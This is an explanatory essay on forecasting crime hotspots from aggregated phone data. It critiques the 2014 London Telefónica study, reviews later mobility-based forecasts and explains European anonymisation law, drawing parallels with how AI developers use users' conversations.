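# Predicting crime hotspots from aggregated phone data, and what it implies for AI developers who learn from user behaviour

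## Phone records, crime maps and AI conversations: the background

Mobile phone companies know roughly where their customers are, because a network has to find a phone before it can connect a call. Researchers have used the resulting records to study traffic, poverty and the spread of disease. They have also used them to predict crime, which is more contentious. A model takes hourly counts of people in each part of a city and forecasts which parts will have the most recorded crime. Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues tried this for London in *Once Upon a Crime* (2014), using data from the phone company Telefónica.

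The conversations people have with AI models are also a record of behaviour, held by developers, the companies that build and run the models. Like the operators, developers acquired this record while providing a service and then found other uses for it.

### What a mobile network records

The basic unit of phone data is the call detail record, which the network creates whenever a subscriber makes or receives a call or text, mainly so that the operator can bill for it. A survey of urban data science by Luca, Campedelli and colleagues (2022), *Inequality, Crime and Public Health*, lists six items in the record of a call: the caller, the person called, the time, the duration, and the antenna at each end. If the other person uses a different operator, the record lacks that person's antenna, as *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* (2021) notes. The record does not include what the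 two people said.

A phone's location is inferred from the antenna it connects to, which according to Luca and colleagues is accurate to about 100 metres in a city and to kilometres in the countryside. Researchers have to estimate the area each antenna serves. *Flooding through the lens of mobile phone activity* (2014) describes a common approximation, Voronoi tessellation, which assigns every point on the map to its nearest tower. Real networks differ from this because a phone is often within reach of several towers, and the network connects it to one based partly on how busy they are.

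Call records have large gaps, since a person who makes two calls a day appears in them only twice that day. Records of internet sessions fill some of the gaps. Signalling data, the routine exchanges between a phone and the network, fill many more because they continue even when the phone isn't being used. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes as an example of the interval between updates from an idle phone. "Phone data" can therefore mean anything from a few points a day to a nearly continuous track, so it's worth checking which kind a study used.

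Turning these records into a count of people takes several steps. The Multi-MNO project's *Deliverable 2.3* (2025), written for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes a version intended as a common European standard. The operator starts with events, each of which records a device, an antenna and a time. It replaces the subscriber's identifier with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same phone. Software discards faulty events, such as those that place a phone in two locations too far apart to travel between in the time available. It then places the remaining events on a grid of squares as small as 100 metres wide and counts the phones in each square.

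The last step is to estimate the number of people from the number of phones. In the simplest version, if an operator serves 30% of the people in an area and counts 60 phones there, the estimate is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200 people. The London figures came from a similar method, using hourly counts of unique calls at each tower. This method assumes that one operator's customers resemble other operators' customers, which may not be true. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) uses call records from a Chilean operator with about 32% of the market. Nearly everyone in Chile had access to a phone, so the concern there is which people appear in one company's voice call records.

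Tables of aggregated phone data often split each count into residents, workers and visitors. To identify residents, the operator has to track individual phones for weeks or months and work out where each one is at night. In the Multi-MNO design, the operator does this inside its own systems and releases only the counts, so nobody outside sees the tracks that the resident count depends on.

### One subscriber in four kinds of data

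Arguments about privacy in this field often go wrong over four words: raw, de-identified, aggregated and anonymous. An invented subscriber helps to keep them apart. Ruth Hale is 63, lives on Elm Road and works at the local hospital. Her operator's raw records for two days look like this:

| Subscriber | Number called | Time | Duration | Antenna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Hale, 07700 900142 | 07700 900388 | Mon 22:47 | 6 min | Elm Road |
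| Ruth Hale, 07700 900142 | 07700 900517 | Tue 10:05 | 1 min | Hospital |
| Ruth Hale, 07700 900142 | 07700 900388 | Tue 22:31 | 9 min | Elm Road |

To de-identify the table, the operator replaces her name and number with a code, say 8c41, and does the same for the people she calls. The three rows remain, and over a month such rows show that 8c41 spends her evenings near Elm Road and her working days at the hospital. Anyone who knows a 63-year-old who lives on Elm Road and works at the hospital can guess who 8c41 is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the example, an app company removes the names from precise 24-hour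 location tracks, but the tracks still reveal each user's home and workplace. Tower records are less precise, so they may point only to a street rather than a house, but each additional place in the record reduces the number of people who fit it.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office also holds that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, in its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a change in the law in 2025. It gives the example of Netflix, which in 2006 published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers with the names removed. Researchers matched some of them to reviews on a public film site, which identified those users and revealed their apparent politics.

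Aggregated data can reveal information about Ruth even though they have no row for her. The operator reports that 12 phones were active near Elm Road on Tuesday between 22:00 and 23:00. A second table, made from the same records, shows that 11 of them belonged to subscribers under 60, which leaves one subscriber aged 60 or over. A neighbour who knows that Ruth is the only person of that age on the road can be fairly sure that she was at home that night. The EDPB gives a similar example with salaries. A company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives the total for the five in one team as €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

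To make counts anonymous, operators commonly start by withholding any count below a set size, which is called small-count suppression. With a threshold of 15, the operator would withhold both the 12 and the 11, and instead publish a figure of 340 phones for Elm Road and the streets around it. This is much better but doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a companion table might give 339 phones for the under-60s. Both figures are above the threshold, but subtracting one from the other singles out Ruth again. To prevent this, the operator has to check its releases against one another or add random noise. Differential privacy adds noise in a way that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the results. The Multi-MNO project removed small counts in its tests with real operators, but according to its report, aggregates that haven't been anonymised "may still carry a small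 residual risk" of re-identification.

In law, whether data are anonymous depends on what someone could do with them. The EDPB's draft sets out three tests. Data pass if they contain no combination of details unique to one individual, if nobody can link them to other records about the same individual, and if nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from them. Data that fail a test need further analysis but may still be anonymous. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

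Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, which the ICO calls the "whose hands?" question. A table of counts might be anonymous for a city planner but still be personal data for the operator, which keeps the underlying rows and might be able to identify Ruth from them. People who call a dataset "anonymised" often mean only that the names were removed, which isn't enough under either regulator's approach.

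### Predicting places and predicting people

Luca and colleagues describe the law of crime concentration, criminologists' term for the finding that most of a city's crime happens in a small number of blocks and streets. The finding goes back to maps that Adolphe Quetelet drew in the nineteenth century, and later studies have confirmed it in many countries. These small areas are called hotspots. A neighbourhood's reputation is not a reliable guide to where they are, since supposedly good districts contain bad streets and supposedly bad districts contain good ones. There is no standard cut-off for a hotspot. The London study counted any area with more crime than the median for the month, a generous definition that includes about half the areas with any recorded crime.

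Crime prediction can be place-based, forecasting where crime will appear in the records, or person-based, forecasting who will commit crime or, as with the risk scores some American courts use, who will reoffend. In 2008 the criminologist David Weisburd urged police to shift their attention from people to places, and Bogomolov and colleagues present their work as part of that shift.

Older place-based models predict crime from past crime. Some smooth earlier incidents into a heat map. Others borrow from earthquake prediction and assume that each crime temporarily raises the odds of another nearby. Bogomolov and colleagues argue for phone data mainly because these models lack the data to make predictions in an area with no recorded crime history. A model that uses phone data can flag such an area if the number of people there changes over the day much as it does in a known hotspot. Both approaches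 count only crimes that someone reported or an officer noticed, and people in some areas report less.

Place-based prediction is gentler in one respect than predictions about individuals, because it names nobody. But officers patrolling a predicted hotspot still question the people there, most of whom have done nothing to raise or lower the forecast.

Research on crime forecasting and on privacy attacks often reports two scores, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It needs to be compared with the accuracy of a trivial guess, because if 10 areas in 100 are hotspots, a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but finds none of them. AUC avoids this problem. Most models give each area a score, and the user picks a cut-off above which an area counts as a hotspot. Plotting the share of hotspots caught against the share of other areas wrongly flagged,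 for every possible cut-off, produces a curve, and AUC is the area under it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hotspot has a higher score than a randomly chosen area that isn't one. A perfect ranking gets 1, while random guessing and a model that always says "no" both get 0.5. AUC is calculated the same way for membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to identify the people whose data went into a release, with those people taking the place of hotspots.

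### What developers do with conversations

Unlike a phone operator's call detail records, an AI developer's records include what people said. A call detail record shows that Ruth rang a clinic, while a conversation with an AI model may include the symptoms. Developers learn from these conversations in three ways, which people tend to conflate in public debate.

AI developers can train models on users' conversations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its output moves closer to example text, or towards answers that users rated well. It uses more or less the whole conversation and produces a model that any number of strangers can query. Most of the detail is lost, but some may remain. A model that can later reproduce pieces of its training text has memorised them. The EDPB's draft treats a model as something like a very complicated aggregate, a store of correlations drawn from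 the original data. Someone who knows a little about a person can prompt the model for more, much as the neighbour used one table to get information from another.

Developers can also study conversations in aggregate, for example to find out how many people use the model for programming or medical questions. Software sorts the conversations into groups, and staff see a description of each group and its size. This is the closest equivalent to the hourly phone count, except that the groups are based on the conversations' content instead of grid squares. A careless description of a group can reveal a personal detail that a count would not.

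The remaining use is watching individual accounts for misuse such as fraud or threats of violence. In crime forecasting terms, it focuses on people rather than places. Typically, software flags an account and a reviewer looks at it. The developer may then warn the user, close the account or make a referral, meaning a report to the police. Anonymous data cannot be used for this because the developer needs to find a particular account. The EDPB's simple cases of data that are not anonymous include data that someone clearly uses to evaluate or influence a specific individual.

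One conversation can be used in all three ways. A question about a toxic chemical might be added to a training set, counted in a tally of chemistry questions, and read by a reviewer. Permission for one of these uses does not necessarily cover the others.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to an operator's counts and to a developer's conversations.

1. Who gave permission? It may have been the person concerned, or only the company. Anonymising the data doesn't make the question go away, because the EDPB's draft treats anonymisation as itself a use of personal data. The company needs a legal basis for it and has to tell people about it.
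2. For what purpose? Operators write call records in order to send bills, and a crime forecast is a long way from a bill. European law has a rule, purpose limitation, against reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.
3. What leaves the holder? It could be rows, counts, a trained model or somebody's name. An operator that runs the analysis itself and hands over counts exposes far less than one that ships de-identified rows.
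4. What can be recovered about a person, and by whom? The EDPB's list of people to consider includes neighbours and rogue employees as well as intelligence agencies. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so an answer that was right in 2013 may be wrong now.
5. Who is acted upon? These may not be the people in the data. In one of the EDPB's examples a bank studies anonymised records of old loans, finds that people with certain attributes tend to default, and marks down a new applicant who was never in the records. The old records can still count as anonymous. Residents of a street on a crime map can be in the applicant's position, with extra patrols outside because of the movements of other people's phones. This is group harm, which reaches people through the area or category they belong to, and better anonymisation does nothing to prevent it.

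## The London study that predicted crime from phone activity

The London study began as an entry in the "Datathon for Social Good", a competition that Telefónica, the Open Data Institute and MIT ran at the O2 Arena in September 2013. The organisers gave contestants phone data for the London area, which Bogomolov and colleagues processed at the event between 2 and 7 September. They published the results in a conference paper in 2014 and a journal article, *Moves on the Street*, in 2015. Nuria Oliver, a co-author, worked for Telefónica's research arm.

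### What the contestants received

The phone data came from Smartsteps, a Telefónica product that divided the London area into 124,119 cells. It gave twelve hourly estimates for each cell: the total number of people present and the numbers of residents, workers, visitors, men, women and people in each of six age brackets. Telefónica estimated the total, called footfall in the study, from the calls at each tower, scaled up to account for its local market share. According to the 2015 article, the age and gender splits relied on estimates from a second firm, the market research company GfK.

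The estimates covered 504 hours over three weeks, from 9 to 15 December 2012 and from 23 December to 5 January 2013, and came to about 750 million numbers. Two of the three weeks fell over Christmas and New Year, so they are an unusual sample of London life.

Contestants also received police records and official statistics. The police records gave the type, location and month of each crime, but not the exact date. The statistics comprised 68 local measures, including house prices, unemployment, election turnout and happiness. They were called "borough profiles", although they described neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. Bogomolov and colleagues attached each crime to the nearest Smartsteps cell and linked the statistics to the cells in a similar way.

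They then divided the cells into two classes by the number of crimes in January 2013. The counts ranged from 1 to 289, with a median of 5. They labelled cells with more than five crimes "high crime" and the rest "low crime". The model's task was to predict each cell's label.

### From hourly counts to a forecast

A forecasting model works with features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of a cell. For each Smartsteps variable, Bogomolov and colleagues calculated the mean, median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and Shannon entropy. They repeated this over windows of an hour, four hours and a day, and then took statistics of the results. One feature, for example, measures how much the daily average percentage of people at home varies between days. It would be higher in a street that mixes flats with offices, where the workers are absent at weekends, than in a street where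 nearly everyone is a resident all week.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly something is spread over categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people in category i. If half the people in a cell are workers, a quarter are residents and a quarter are visitors, the entropy is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2), or 1.5 bits. If 90% are residents and the other two groups have 5% each, it falls to 0.57 bits, and if everyone is a resident it is zero.

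Bogomolov and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that many types of people pass through a place. But they calculated it separately for each variable, so the entropy for people over 60, for example, seems to describe how that group's presence was spread over time. A cell with the same number of people over 60 at every hour would then score high, even if nobody else went there. This makes it hard to conclude anything about social diversity from these features.

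The process produced about 6,000 features, many of them near-duplicates. The team ranked them by how much each one helped to separate high-crime from low-crime cells, and kept 68. They rightly did this without using the cells reserved for the final test. Only six of the 68 came from the official statistics, among them the share of working-age people claiming out-of-work benefits and the share of residents born abroad, and none of the six ranked in the top 20. Eleven of the top 20 concerned the percentage of people at home, and eight used entropy.

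The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree classifies a cell by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the cell's features. The trees are built with some randomness, and the forest's prediction is their majority vote. The team also tried logistic regression, neural networks and other methods, but the random forest did best, and they report only its scores.

### The scores

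Bogomolov and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the cells, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 20%. The 2014 paper gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "high crime" | 53.15% | 0.50 |
| Official statistics only | 62.18% | 0.58 |
| Phone data only | 68.37% | 0.63 |
| Phone data and official statistics | 69.54% | 0.64 |

The "almost 70%" accuracy in the paper's abstract is therefore about 16 percentage points better than giving the same answer every time. The model that used only phone data was about six points more accurate than the one that used only official statistics. Combining the two sources added only another 1.2 points, and the margins of error for the combined and phone-only models overlap.

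It isn't clear how fair the comparison with the official statistics was, because Bogomolov and colleagues describe the statistics-only model in two different ways. In one place they write that it used the features that survived selection, which would mean six features against 62 from the phone data, a serious handicap. In another they write that it had as many variables as the combined model, which suggests all 68 original measures.

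The 2015 article breaks down the predictions for the 3,070 cells in the test:

| | Actually low crime | Actually high crime |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted low | 907 | 426 |
| Model predicted high | 531 | 1,206 |

The model flagged 1,737 cells as high crime, correctly in 1,206 cases and wrongly in 531 (30.6%). It also missed 426 of the 1,632 cells that were high crime, about a quarter. A police force that sent extra patrols to every flagged cell would have sent three in ten of them to places with five or fewer recorded crimes that month.

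These counts give an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 69.54% in the 2014 paper. The difference is about 22 cells, and rerunning a partly random method could easily produce it.

The 2014 paper's AUC of 0.64 is more puzzling because it is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 69.54%. If a model only labels cells as high-crime or low-crime, its AUC is the average of the share of high-crime cells it labels correctly and the share of low-crime cells it labels correctly. For the 2015 counts, these shares are 73.9% and 63.1%, so the AUC is 0.68. A model that ranks cells by score would normally do at least as well. Bogomolov and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the AUC.

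The 2014 paper's labels are also a problem, because it puts 53.15% of cells in the high-crime class, yet at most half of any set of numbers can be above its median. The team may have counted cells with exactly five crimes as high, or swapped the two labels. If they swapped the labels, the false alarms are 426 out of 1,333, or 32%. The conclusion is much the same either way.

### How hard the test was

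Six crimes in a month is a low threshold for a hotspot. A cell with six reports of shoplifting would get the same label as the one with 289 crimes. A police force with a limited number of patrols needs to pick out the worst few per cent of places, and the study didn't test whether the model could do that.

The team also appears to have left out every cell with no crime. The lowest count in the data is one, and the test set of 3,070 cells was 20% of the data, which implies about 15,350 cells in total, when Smartsteps had 124,119. If so, the model only had to separate places with some crime from places with more.

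About 8,200 of the 124,119 cells were high crime. If the model raised false alarms across the whole map at the same rate as among the low-crime cells in the test, about 37%, it would catch roughly 6,000 real hotspots and wrongly flag nearly 43,000 other cells. Only about one flag in eight would be correct. The true share would probably be higher, because many crime-free cells may be easy to rule out, but it can't be calculated from the published accuracy.

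Splitting the cells at random made the test easier too. Smartsteps cells were small, so the calls at one tower could feed the estimates for several neighbouring cells, and many cells shared the same official statistics. A test cell will therefore often have close neighbours in the training data with similar features and similar crime, and the model can do well by matching test cells to their neighbours. A stricter test would hold back whole districts from training.

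The study's most important omission is a comparison with past crime. Hotspots tend to stay where they are, so the obvious baseline for any forecasting model is a rule that predicts the same places as last month. The contestants had the crime records for December 2012, which would have been enough to test this rule, but Bogomolov and colleagues compared their model only with official statistics and a baseline that gave every area the same answer. *Predictive Modeling of Human Behavior* (Bogomolov, 2017), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, reprints the 2014 scores without adding the comparison.

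The case for phone data rested on places with no crime history, but supporting it would have required scoring those places separately. The model also was not strictly predicting the "next month", because its phone data included the first five days of January, the month whose crimes it was predicting.

The phone data clearly contained information about where crime was recorded, and three weeks of counts predicted it better than statistics that are expensive to collect and quickly go out of date. But the study doesn't show whether phone data would improve on the crime maps a police force already has.

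### The privacy claim

In the 2015 article, the researchers write that their approach raises "minimal—if any—privacy concerns" because the data were aggregated and anonymised. They worked with estimates for cells and never had a record for any one subscriber. If Ruth Hale, the invented subscriber from Elm Road, had been a Telefónica customer in London, their data would have included her only as a small part of several totals, such as the over-60s and the residents of her cell.

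Aggregation is a real protection, and much better than giving contestants 504 hours of de-identified tracks. Its strength depends on the size of the groups, which were small. About eight million people lived in London at the time, an average of roughly 65 per Smartsteps cell, or about 11 in each of the six age brackets, and the figures were updated every hour. The neighbourhoods used for official statistics have at least 1,000 residents each, and Bogomolov explains that official areas have a minimum population to avoid the risk of re-identification.

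In their 2014 paper, Bogomolov and colleagues mention neither small-count suppression nor added noise, though Telefónica may have used such protections before the datathon. Scaling up by market share also blurs the figures a little, but it wasn't designed to protect anyone. Readers can't check the claim without knowing what the company did. Researchers have since recovered individuals' movements from counts of this general kind.

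Telefónica decided to release the data without asking its subscribers. The London crime study drew on the phone use of a large part of the city, and the thesis cites the datathon's terms and conditions as permission. Another chapter uses phone logs to recognise the daily stress of individual graduate students at an American university, with 72.28% accuracy. For its experiments on people in the United States, the thesis instead cites the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects.

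The authors treated aggregated data as outside the scope of research ethics, as was common. Their claim concerns only the people whose phones were counted and does not cover the effect of a forecast on the residents of a flagged cell.

### What mobility data adds

Two plausible theories lead to opposite predictions about how the number of people in a place affects crime. Routine activity theory holds that a crime needs an offender, a target and the absence of anyone who might step in. Busy places bring offenders and targets together, so by this theory they should have more crime. The urban writer Jane Jacobs argued that people on the street watch over it, so busy places should have less crime.

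Early phone studies didn't settle the question. A survey by Luca and colleagues describes another London study from 2014, in which Traunmueller and co-authors found less crime in areas with a wider mix of ages and a higher proportion of visitors. The survey also covers later studies that used phone data to examine thefts in a large Chinese city and violence in Manchester on Saturday nights. De Nadai and co-authors combined call records with data on residents and buildings in Bogotá, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles, and found that these predicted crime better together than separately.

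For forecasting, the direction of the effect matters less than whether the data improve a model that already has good information. *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction* (Kadar and Pletikosa, 2018) tested this in New York. The study predicted the yearly number of crimes in 2,154 census tracts, using check-ins on the app Foursquare, subway turnstile counts and more than 340 million taxi rides. It scored each model by R², the share of the variation in crime the model explains, where 1 is perfect.

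| Information used | R² on tracts the model hadn't seen | R² on the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Census and venues | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Census, venues and mobility | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement came from a list of the shops, restaurants and other venues in each tract, which contains no information about anyone's movements. Adding mobility data raised R² by another 0.04 on new tracts and by nothing on the following year. The gain was larger for grand larceny, a category of theft that includes pickpocketing, where R² on new tracts rose from 0.53 to 0.59. This makes sense because pickpockets need crowds. Mobility data brought no gain over the venues for assaults, or for burglaries, which don't depend on crowds.

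The right-hand column also suggests how much the London study lost by leaving out past crime. Kadar and Pletikosa found it much easier to predict next year's crime in familiar tracts because crime levels there changed little from year to year, but they didn't use past crime as a baseline either.

*Leveraging Mobility Flows from Location Technology Platforms to Test Crime Pattern Theory* (Kadar, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020) used Foursquare data from San Francisco, Philadelphia and Chicago to predict crime for each hour of the week. In San Francisco, adding mobility data to a random forest cut the mean squared error by 30.98% compared with a model based on past crime. This substantial gain is the best evidence among these studies that mobility data can improve on an ordinary crime map. Places with more check-ins and more people passing through also had more crime, which favours routine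 activity theory over Jacobs, at least in those cities.

Part of this gain may come from the hourly timescale. Past crime is a good guide to which neighbourhoods are dangerous, but a weaker guide to when they are most dangerous, because a tract has few crimes in any given hour. Data on when people are around could help predict the timing.

*Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli, 2025) is the most demanding test and one of the most recent. The researchers divided Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia into cells of 0.2 square kilometres and predicted whether each cell would have a crime in the next 12 hours. They had five years of data on burglary, vehicle theft, assault, homicide and robbery. Their mobility data came from Advan, a company that draws on 100 million phones, and recorded hourly visits to shops, hospitals, churches and other places.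 Their neural network treated each city as a video, with each 12-hour period as a frame and each cell as a pixel, and predicted the next frame. They trained it on earlier periods and tested it on later ones, as a real forecast requires.

They also kept the crime-free cells, which made up between 98% and 99.4% of the data. The network identified more than 65% of the cells where a crime occurred, but its precision, the share of flagged cells that had a crime, was below 10% in every city. Precision rises to about 50% if a crime in a neighbouring cell also counts as a success. Albors Zumel and colleagues defend this more generous measure by pointing out that an officer can walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes, though that does less to reassure people who live in a wrongly flagged cell.

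The researchers trained the network with and without mobility data, keeping past crime and census data in both versions. Adding mobility data raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of crimes correctly predicted, by between 1.5% and 6.7%, depending on the city and on whether the model used two or 14 days of past data. These must be relative changes, because the same table shows precision rising by 14 in one case and precision never reached 10%, but the researchers sometimes call them percentage points. F1 stayed below 0.19, so even the largest gain was little more than 0.01. Census data helped more than mobility data in every comparison.

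The benefit was consistent but small. It was larger with two days of history than with 14, which fits the idea that mobility data partly stands in for missing crime records. Albors Zumel and colleagues did not compare their network with the models borrowed from earthquake prediction, so any advantage over the established place-based methods is unmeasured. They warn that using their forecasts to allocate police could lead to unjustified overpolicing, and present the work as research into crime rather than advice on enforcement.

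Other recent work tries to bring such forecasts to places with less data. *Network-Based Transfer Learning Helps Improve Short-Term Crime Prediction Accuracy* (2024) predicts whether a census tract will have a crime the next day, using past crime and ten measures of the volume and variety of movement. It applies what a model has learned in regions with plentiful mobility data to regions with little. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) does not train a model on local crime. The researchers described areas and the movements through them to general-purpose language models, and asked for estimates of income, population density and crime. GPT-5.4 identified several of the cities' crime hotspots, although its crime maps matched the real ones less reliably than its population density maps did. A prompt and a table of counts may soon be enough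 to make a forecast that once required a datathon team and a purpose-built model.

The search for better forecasts also creates pressure to use more revealing data. Albors Zumel and colleagues call the lack of individual trajectories arguably the main limitation of their study. Kadar and colleagues came closer to having them, with pairs of consecutive check-ins by the same user, from which Foursquare had removed names and all trips to or from home. In San Francisco, check-in counts alone, which an operator could release as aggregated data, reduced the error by 28.86%. Following users from one place to the next brought the reduction to 30.98%.

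## The EE data discussed with the London police, and the law on reusing phone records

In May 2013, four months before the London datathon, the Sunday Times ran a story headlined "Secrets of 27m mobile phones offered to police", according to The Fonecast's *EE and Ipsos MORI defend their privacy policies following Sunday Times report* (2013). The newspaper reported that the polling company Ipsos MORI had offered London's Metropolitan Police data about the phones, which belonged to customers of EE, then Britain's largest mobile operator. EE and Ipsos MORI both denied offering anyone's personal data, and their defence relied mostly on how the law treats anonymous data.

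### What the newspaper alleged and what the companies replied

According to Research Live's *Ipsos Mori denies claims of personal data selling*, the Sunday Times listed customers' gender, age, postcode, websites visited, the times of their texts and their location during calls. The newspaper cited promotional documents offering real-time tracking and six months of past records. Open Rights Group's *EE selling your data to pollsters and police* says the article also described conversations between Ipsos MORI and the police about tracking individual protesters after a demonstration. The group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain, thought a major company was unlikely to go that far. It still wanted an investigation, partly because employees of T-Mobile, which later became part of EE, had been caught selling customer data in 2009.

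Ipsos MORI replied that it received no names, addresses, postcodes or phone numbers, and reported only on groups of 50 or more customers. It could see how many people had visited a website but not the details of any visit. Its chief executive, Ben Page, said the police might learn, for example, which travel, crime and information sites people looked at while in the West End.

The police confirmed an initial meeting about whether the research could "assist with tackling crime in London", but told TechWeekEurope that they had not offered to buy data and did not intend to. The Sunday Times reported that the police had been in talks about paying for some of the data and had pulled out after the newspaper contacted them. Ipsos MORI called the meeting a general discussion about population flows.

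EE (2013) stated that it "had no knowledge of any meeting between Ipsos and the Met Police". It confirmed that each group contained at least 50 people, said most had more than 1,000, and denied supplying data in real time. Open Rights Group's *Mobile data for sale* recounts that EE later told campaigners someone had mixed up the slides for a sales presentation. The slides described everything EE held about its customers, most of which was never meant to be part of the product.

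That explanation is plausible, and nothing in these accounts shows that any data reached the police. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, spoke to both companies and decided to take no action. But EE's defence is also an admission that the company did not know its partner was discussing its customers' data with the police.

A minimum group size of 50 is fairly strong small-count suppression. Telefónica, the operator behind the London crime study, used a minimum of ten and rounded smaller groups up to ten, according to *Cashing in on your mobile*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Ruiz, 2016). If Telefónica applied the same rule to the datathon data, the average of about 11 people per age bracket in each cell was barely above that minimum.

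No minimum group size prevents someone from learning about one person by subtracting the counts for two large groups that differ only by that person. The Open Rights Group raised this with EE and pointed out that checking each query separately would miss it. EE's main protection was that Ipsos MORI couldn't search the database itself. It had to send requests to EE, which vetted the answers.

### What European law requires of an operator

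The European Union's 2002 *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (the ePrivacy Directive) sets special rules for phone records. It defines traffic data as any data that an operator processes to carry a communication or bill for it. When the invented subscriber Ruth Hale rings a friend from Elm Road, the time and duration of the call and the antenna it uses are all traffic data. Her phone also contacts the network when she isn't using it, and Ruiz explains that the records of those contacts are more likely to count as location data, which have their own rules.

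| | Traffic data (Article 6) | Other location data (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The antenna that carried Ruth's call | Updates from her idle phone |
| Basic rule | Erase or make anonymous once the communication no longer needs it | Use only if anonymous or with consent |
| Billing | Allowed until the customer can no longer dispute the bill | No equivalent exception |
| Uses that consent allows | Marketing communications services, and "value added services" | "Value added services" |
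| Right to change one's mind | Withdraw consent at any time | The same, plus a free and simple way to pause |

A value added service is one that needs these data for more than transmitting a communication or billing for it. Ruiz argues that the phrase implies some value for the customer. The directive's definition doesn't require that, so a crime map might qualify. The operator would still need the consent of every subscriber whose records it used.

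Britain copied these rules into its own regulations in 2003. They are stricter than general data-protection law, which gives companies several grounds for using personal data without consent. EE told Ruiz that it had legitimate business reasons for its analytics, but such reasons aren't enough to justify using traffic or location data.

EE also argued in 2013 that its customers had consented, because its privacy policy mentioned "aggregated statistics" for third parties. This argument was weak, because in 2005 the EU's privacy regulators had adopted an opinion that people cannot consent to the use of their location data merely by accepting a service's general terms and conditions. EE's better argument was that the data were anonymous, so it didn't need consent.

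### When data count as anonymous

The test in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". A company has to consider the cost, time and available technology, and other people's means as well as its own. British law uses the same words.

The ICO tells companies to apply the test by imagining a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and is willing to ask around. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. For valuable data, companies should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law. Companies can ignore purely hypothetical risks, and a lucky guess doesn't count as identification.

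Ruth's neighbour, who used two small counts to work out that she was at home, would count as a motivated intruder. With one total for several streets, the neighbour could only have guessed whether she was there.

Whether people can be identified from a dataset can change over time, so the ICO expects companies to repeat the assessment. In its example, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth, because the programme has shrunk and press reports have made its participants easier to recognise.

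The answer can also differ between the company that holds the original records and the one that receives a stripped-down version. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with random codes and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key that linked codes to names. Some commenters complained that the agency had never told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

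The court held that coded data aren't automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which had the key, but they might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers from other information. The comments would count as personal data again if Deloitte passed them to someone who could identify the writers.

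But the agency still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify people, whether or not the recipient can. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

The case arose under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses the same concepts. A research company that receives coded rows of phone data may be able to treat them as anonymous, but the operator still has to tell its customers that such companies receive the data. The ruling is less relevant to counts of 50 or more, because the comments in the case were individual-level data. It also doesn't bind British courts, although the ICO likewise considers who holds the data.

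### How anonymisation removes the duty to ask

Suppose Ruth is an EE customer and the police want to know how many people are around Elm Road late in the evening.

1. Ruth makes a call at 22:31, and EE records it so that it can bill her. The record is personal data, so purpose limitation restricts its reuse.
2. EE could ask Ruth whether it may use the record for a study of crime. She could refuse, or agree and later change her mind.
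3. Instead, EE counts the phones in the area and reports a total of 340. If nobody can reasonably pick Ruth out of that total, it is anonymous. EE has met the ePrivacy rules by the other route and doesn't need her consent.
4. The GDPR's principles don't apply to anonymous data, and purpose limitation is one of those principles. The police can use the total to plan patrols, and so can a supermarket that is choosing where to open a shop. Either can pass it on. Ruth has no right to hear about these uses or to object to them.

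Once phone records are anonymised, nobody has to decide whether using them for policing is compatible with collecting them for billing. Anonymisation removes the protections of both consent and purpose limitation. These protect people in different ways, since a use can be unwelcome even if it reveals nothing about anyone.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the operator still needs a legal basis for step 3 and must tell customers about it. An operator can also limit later uses by contract. EE's contracts prohibited clients from trying to identify its customers. EE could also have prohibited police use, but no privacy law required it to.

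Ruiz makes a good case that the operators overlooked part of the process when they justified acting without consent on the grounds that their final reports were anonymous. Before combining customers' data into totals, they built and kept a profile of each customer. EE's profiles included location, age, gender, monthly spending and websites visited, stored under a scrambled version of the phone number. Telefónica used about 18 months of history and recorded each person's home and workplace, blurred to two kilometres.

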